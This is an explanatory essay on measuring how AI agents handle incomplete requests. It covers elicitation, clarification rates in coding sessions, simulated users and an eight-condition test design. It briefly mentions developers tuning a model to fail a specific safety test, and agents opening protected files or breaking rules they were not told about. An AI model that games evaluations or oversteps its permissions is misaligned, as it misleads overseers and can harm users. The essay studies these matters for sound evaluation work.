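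Searching for the best configuration can inflate its score. Suppose ten configurations each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and an evaluator runs each on 50 tasks. If the results vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 61% on average through luck alone. To avoid this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends separate sets of tasks for exploring, tuning and final testing. It leaves most questions about agents to other documents but says that many of the same practices apply to agents.

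The guidance also asks evaluators to report reasoning effort, and to elicit a model to the level that suits what they are measuring, which is not always its maximum. That matters here because one of its suggestions, refining instructions to reduce ambiguity, could remove the very difficulty under test. With the pit-stop request, each change to the configuration alters what a high score would show:

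| Change to the configuration | Ability that a high score would show |
|---|---|
| State that "quick" means under 22 seconds | Writing the query |
| Say that a detail is missing | Working out which detail and asking for it |
| Add a general reminder to every request, complete or not | Judging when to ask, with a reminder |
| Provide a question tool and no reminder | Judging when to ask, unprompted |

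All four are legitimate tests. The error is to use a result from the first row to support a claim about the last.

### Which result a safety evaluator or a buyer needs

An evaluator assessing deliberate misuse needs to know what a model can do for a skilled user. METR (2024) argued that ordinary settings are a poor guide to this, because attackers may retrain a stolen model, and users of a public one will try many prompts and tools. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to make a model look safe by adjusting it to fail the particular test. A skilled attacker can write a complete request, so high scores on fully specified tasks are relevant. A less skilled attacker may not know which details to supply, so an agent that identifies the missing details and asks for them could be more dangerous than one that guesses. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation partly to represent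 attackers with different skills and resources.

Accidents require a different measurement. If an agent opens protected files because the user didn't say they were off limits, the evaluator needs to know how often this happens with the prompts and permissions people actually use. Adding instructions that force the agent to ask first would make it look safer than it is. The International Network distinguishes tests of how a model tends to behave from tests of capability, and a safety assessment that covers misuse and accidents needs both kinds.

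A buyer mainly needs to know how well the agent scores in ordinary use, on requests written by the people who will use it, along with what it costs and how often it interrupts them. The elicited score is still useful if the buyer can change the instructions or tools, because it shows how much the agent might improve without a new model.

### How often real requests have gaps

How much underspecified tasks matter to a buyer depends on how common they are. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions containing more than 229,000 user prompts. The sessions come from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

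Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its work after another 45.7%. This pushback includes failure reports and rejected code as well as corrections, so it doesn't mean that half of all requests were underspecified.

Many turns, such as a request to commit finished code, need no question, so judging whether 3% is too low requires knowing how often one was needed. Sessions average about 13 prompts, so if every turn had the same 3% chance of a question, about a third of sessions would contain one. That share would be lower if questions clustered in a few sessions.

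Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more favourable results. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Baumann and colleagues note that they found a much lower rate of stops than Anthropic did. Different users, periods and ways of classifying a stop could all contribute to the difference.

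*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about gaps in instructions. Software experts examined 100 SWE-chat sessions of more than eight turns. The opening instruction was only incomplete in 24 sessions, only incorrect in 14 and both in nine, so 47 had a gap. Allowing only for sampling error, the rate in such sessions is between about 37% and 57%. The rate across all sessions may be lower, because sessions that begin with a poor instruction are more likely to run past eight turns.

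In none of the 47 sessions would carrying out the instruction literally have finished the job. The agents handled them as follows:

| What the agent did | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Followed the instruction literally | 22 |
| Asked about an ambiguity but accepted the user's mistaken picture of the problem | 16 |
| Recognised the gap and acted to close it | 9 |

The 16 sessions in the middle row show why counting questions is not enough. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, a program can't find a package, and the user tells the agent to reinstall the package. It is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. Asking which version to install would count as a clarification request but would not fix the error.

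Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a different prompt would help. They wrote 390 scenarios in which the user has a mistaken belief and asked six models for a solution. Telling the models to work out what the user believed and use that in the solution usually improved the result. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 13 points on average and Qwen3.8-27B almost 12. The models were therefore more capable than their answers to an ordinary request for help had suggested. But every scenario contained a mistaken belief, so the prompt pointed the models towards the difficulty, and the experiment doesn't show how the prompt would affect answers to users who were right.

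### How the simulated user changes the score

The same agent's score on the same tasks depends on who answers its questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pit-stop agent asks a question in 40% of runs. In half of those it asks for the threshold, and in the other half it writes only "Could you clarify the request?" It solves 60% of tasks when it has the threshold, and otherwise guesses it correctly 5% of the time.

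The same agent behaviour would produce different success rates depending on how the user replies. If a cooperative user supplies the threshold in response to either message, the agent's success rate would rise to about 26%. If a strict user answers only the specific question and the agent has to guess otherwise, it would be 14%. If the agent stops to wait for a reply and none comes, it would be about 2%.

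Most tests of clarification use a fairly cooperative user. In a typical dialogue from *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), the simulated user asks when "a big game" is without saying that they mean a Lakers basketball game in October. When the agent asks for clarification, the user includes the relevant details in the reply. This suits a test of whether agents ask, but it makes every clarifying question more useful than it would be with a person who is busy or doesn't know the answer.

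Simulated users also make mistakes that can affect the agent. Gholami and colleagues added a program that checks each message for problems such as repetition or invented facts and rewrites it if needed. It rewrote 536 of 1,272 messages, and in a blind comparison of 120 pairs, people preferred the rewritten message 63% of the time. The rewrites improved the messages, but this is not yet evidence that agents perform with the simulator as they would with people.

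### Personas

A simulator can also imitate different kinds of user. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) uses three personas based on behaviour in SWE-chat. The "expert nitpicker" keeps a stable goal and makes precise corrections, the "vague requester" leaves most decisions to the agent, and the "mind changer" reverses direction partway through. The study tested each persona on 11 software issues with Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenCode, and compared the results with a single run on the original issue.

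| User | Issues resolved | Runs that broke working code | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert nitpicker | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 3.3 |
| Mind changer | 4 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 3.4 |
| Vague requester | 3 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 2.7 |
| None, original issue | 3 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 1.0 |

On one issue, the vague requester asked the agent to make sure its fix worked in every case. The agent rewrote much of the file and broke ten tests that had passed before, whereas it produced a working fix with the nitpicker and with the mind changer. Vague requests could plausibly cause damage this way, but the totals are too close to show a general effect. The agent succeeded on three issues with the vague requester and three with the original issue, but only one issue was common to both sets, so chance may have decided many of the outcomes.

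The simulator further complicates the comparison because it has access to the full issue and the reference solution, so it can help the agent with the code as well as the requirements. In one conversation, the nitpicker dictated the exact assignment the agent should write.

### Checks against real people

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ties its simulator more closely to real users. It turns 109 recorded coding sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat, into repeatable tasks. The simulated user starts with the original request, later gives the original user's corrections and new requirements when the agent's work calls for them, and otherwise stays silent.

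Wu and colleagues then showed judges pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and asked which was real. The judges chose the simulated one as real in 46% of 312 judgements (95% interval about 41% to 52%), so they could not reliably tell the two apart.

A simulator that seems realistic may not produce the same results as real users. For most of the agents tested, the simulator conveyed between 72% and 74% of what the original users had asked for, on a measure that weights the requests. An agent could therefore lose marks for a requirement it never received. The simulator also can't interrupt the agent during a turn, as people do in SWE-chat.

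The choice of tasks also limits what the check can show about missing information. Wu and colleagues started from 11,260 sessions and kept fewer than 1%, favouring those with clear goals and testable outcomes. They acknowledge that ambiguous and open-ended tasks get little coverage. HiL-Bench, by contrast, kept tasks that agents almost never passed without asking. Neither benchmark therefore estimates success on a typical day's requests. Brehme and colleagues have not yet compared their simulated conversations with real ones.

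Studies that give people and simulators the same tasks provide stronger evidence. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, keeping the agent fixed. The simulators behaved more uniformly, objected less when something went wrong and volunteered more information at the start, which can spare the agent from having to notice that a detail is missing. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded.

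The direction of the error isn't always the same. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work with agents on simulated shopping requests. Compared with the results from real users, simulators made agents look worse on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to nine points, which is about as large as the gain from the separate intent agent in *Ask or Assume?*

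An unusually helpful simulator will tend to exaggerate the benefit of a method that makes an agent ask more questions, because the agent receives more of the simulator's replies. When researchers compare results with and without the method, this error would cancel out only if it were the same in both conditions.

### A test that would separate the explanations

To distinguish between the three views, researchers could take a set of complete tasks and make an incomplete version of each. Agents would attempt both versions with the method on and off, and with and without a user to ask, giving eight conditions. The agent's instructions would be the same for complete and incomplete tasks, so that only the request and the environment could reveal that a detail was missing. Researchers would also record whether the agent could find the missing detail in the environment or could get it only from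 the user.

The table shows invented results for details that only the user knows. In each cell, the first figure is with the method off and the second is with it on. The last column counts runs that broke any rule in the original task, even if the incomplete request left that rule out.

| Request | User available | Success | Questions per run | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | 60% → 70% | – | 2% → 2% |
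| Complete | Yes | 60% → 70% | 0.1 → 0.3 | 2% → 2% |
| Incomplete | No | 12% → 14% | – | 20% → 23% |
| Incomplete | Yes | 18% → 42% | 0.2 → 1.1 | 18% → 9% |

Without a user, the method adds 10 points on complete requests and 2 on incomplete ones, a difference of 8 points. With or without the method, the agent's score on incomplete requests is a fifth of its score on complete ones. The method therefore improves the agent's work but not its ability to guess the missing detail, as expected from the argument from information theory.

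With a user, the same method adds 24 points on incomplete requests, and the difference in gains becomes −14. The formula from the previous section implies that the share of runs in which the agent gets an answer rose from 12.5% to 50%, if the agent uses an answer as well as it would have used the original detail. Supporters of aiming computation at the gap would expect this result, which an experiment without a user would not have shown.

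Other results in the bottom row would support different conclusions. If the agent still asked 0.2 questions per run and success rose only to 21%, the method would have improved the work without making the agent more likely to ask. That would fit the view that models need training in when to ask, though confirming it would require running the same test with training as the method. If questions rose to 1.1 per run and success still reached only 21%, the agent would be asking badly or failing to use the answers. Adding a condition that supplies the missing detail partway through, whether or not the agent asks, would show which.

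The rule column shows a drawback that success rates can hide. Without a user, the method in the example makes the agent slightly more likely to break a rule it was never told about, perhaps because the agent gets further with the task. A safety evaluator would want to know this even if success had risen by much more than two points.

A buyer could weight the rows by the mix of requests they expect. If 30% of requests are incomplete and a user is available, overall success rises from 47% to 62%. The agent's questions per 100 requests rise from 13 to 54, and 21 of those 54 are about requests that were already complete.

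The comparison is fair only if both agents get equal resources. If the method doubles the agent's compute, the plain agent should get the same amount. It could, for instance, make a second attempt, with a rule for choosing between the two that doesn't use the answer key. Researchers would also have to count the time users spend replying, since a method can save tokens by passing work to a person. And they would have to choose the prompts using separate tasks, including fully specified ones, so that an instruction to ask about everything can't score best.

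With 400 tasks in each of the eight conditions, such a test would need 3,200 runs. If the scores were independent, the margin of error on each difference in gains would still be eight or nine points. The −14 in the example would clearly differ from zero, but the 8 would be borderline. Using the same tasks in every condition should narrow the margin somewhat.

Finally, real people would replace the simulated user on some of the tasks, with the method on and with it off. Differences in absolute scores between real and simulated users would not undermine the conclusion, provided the method's gain was about the same with both.
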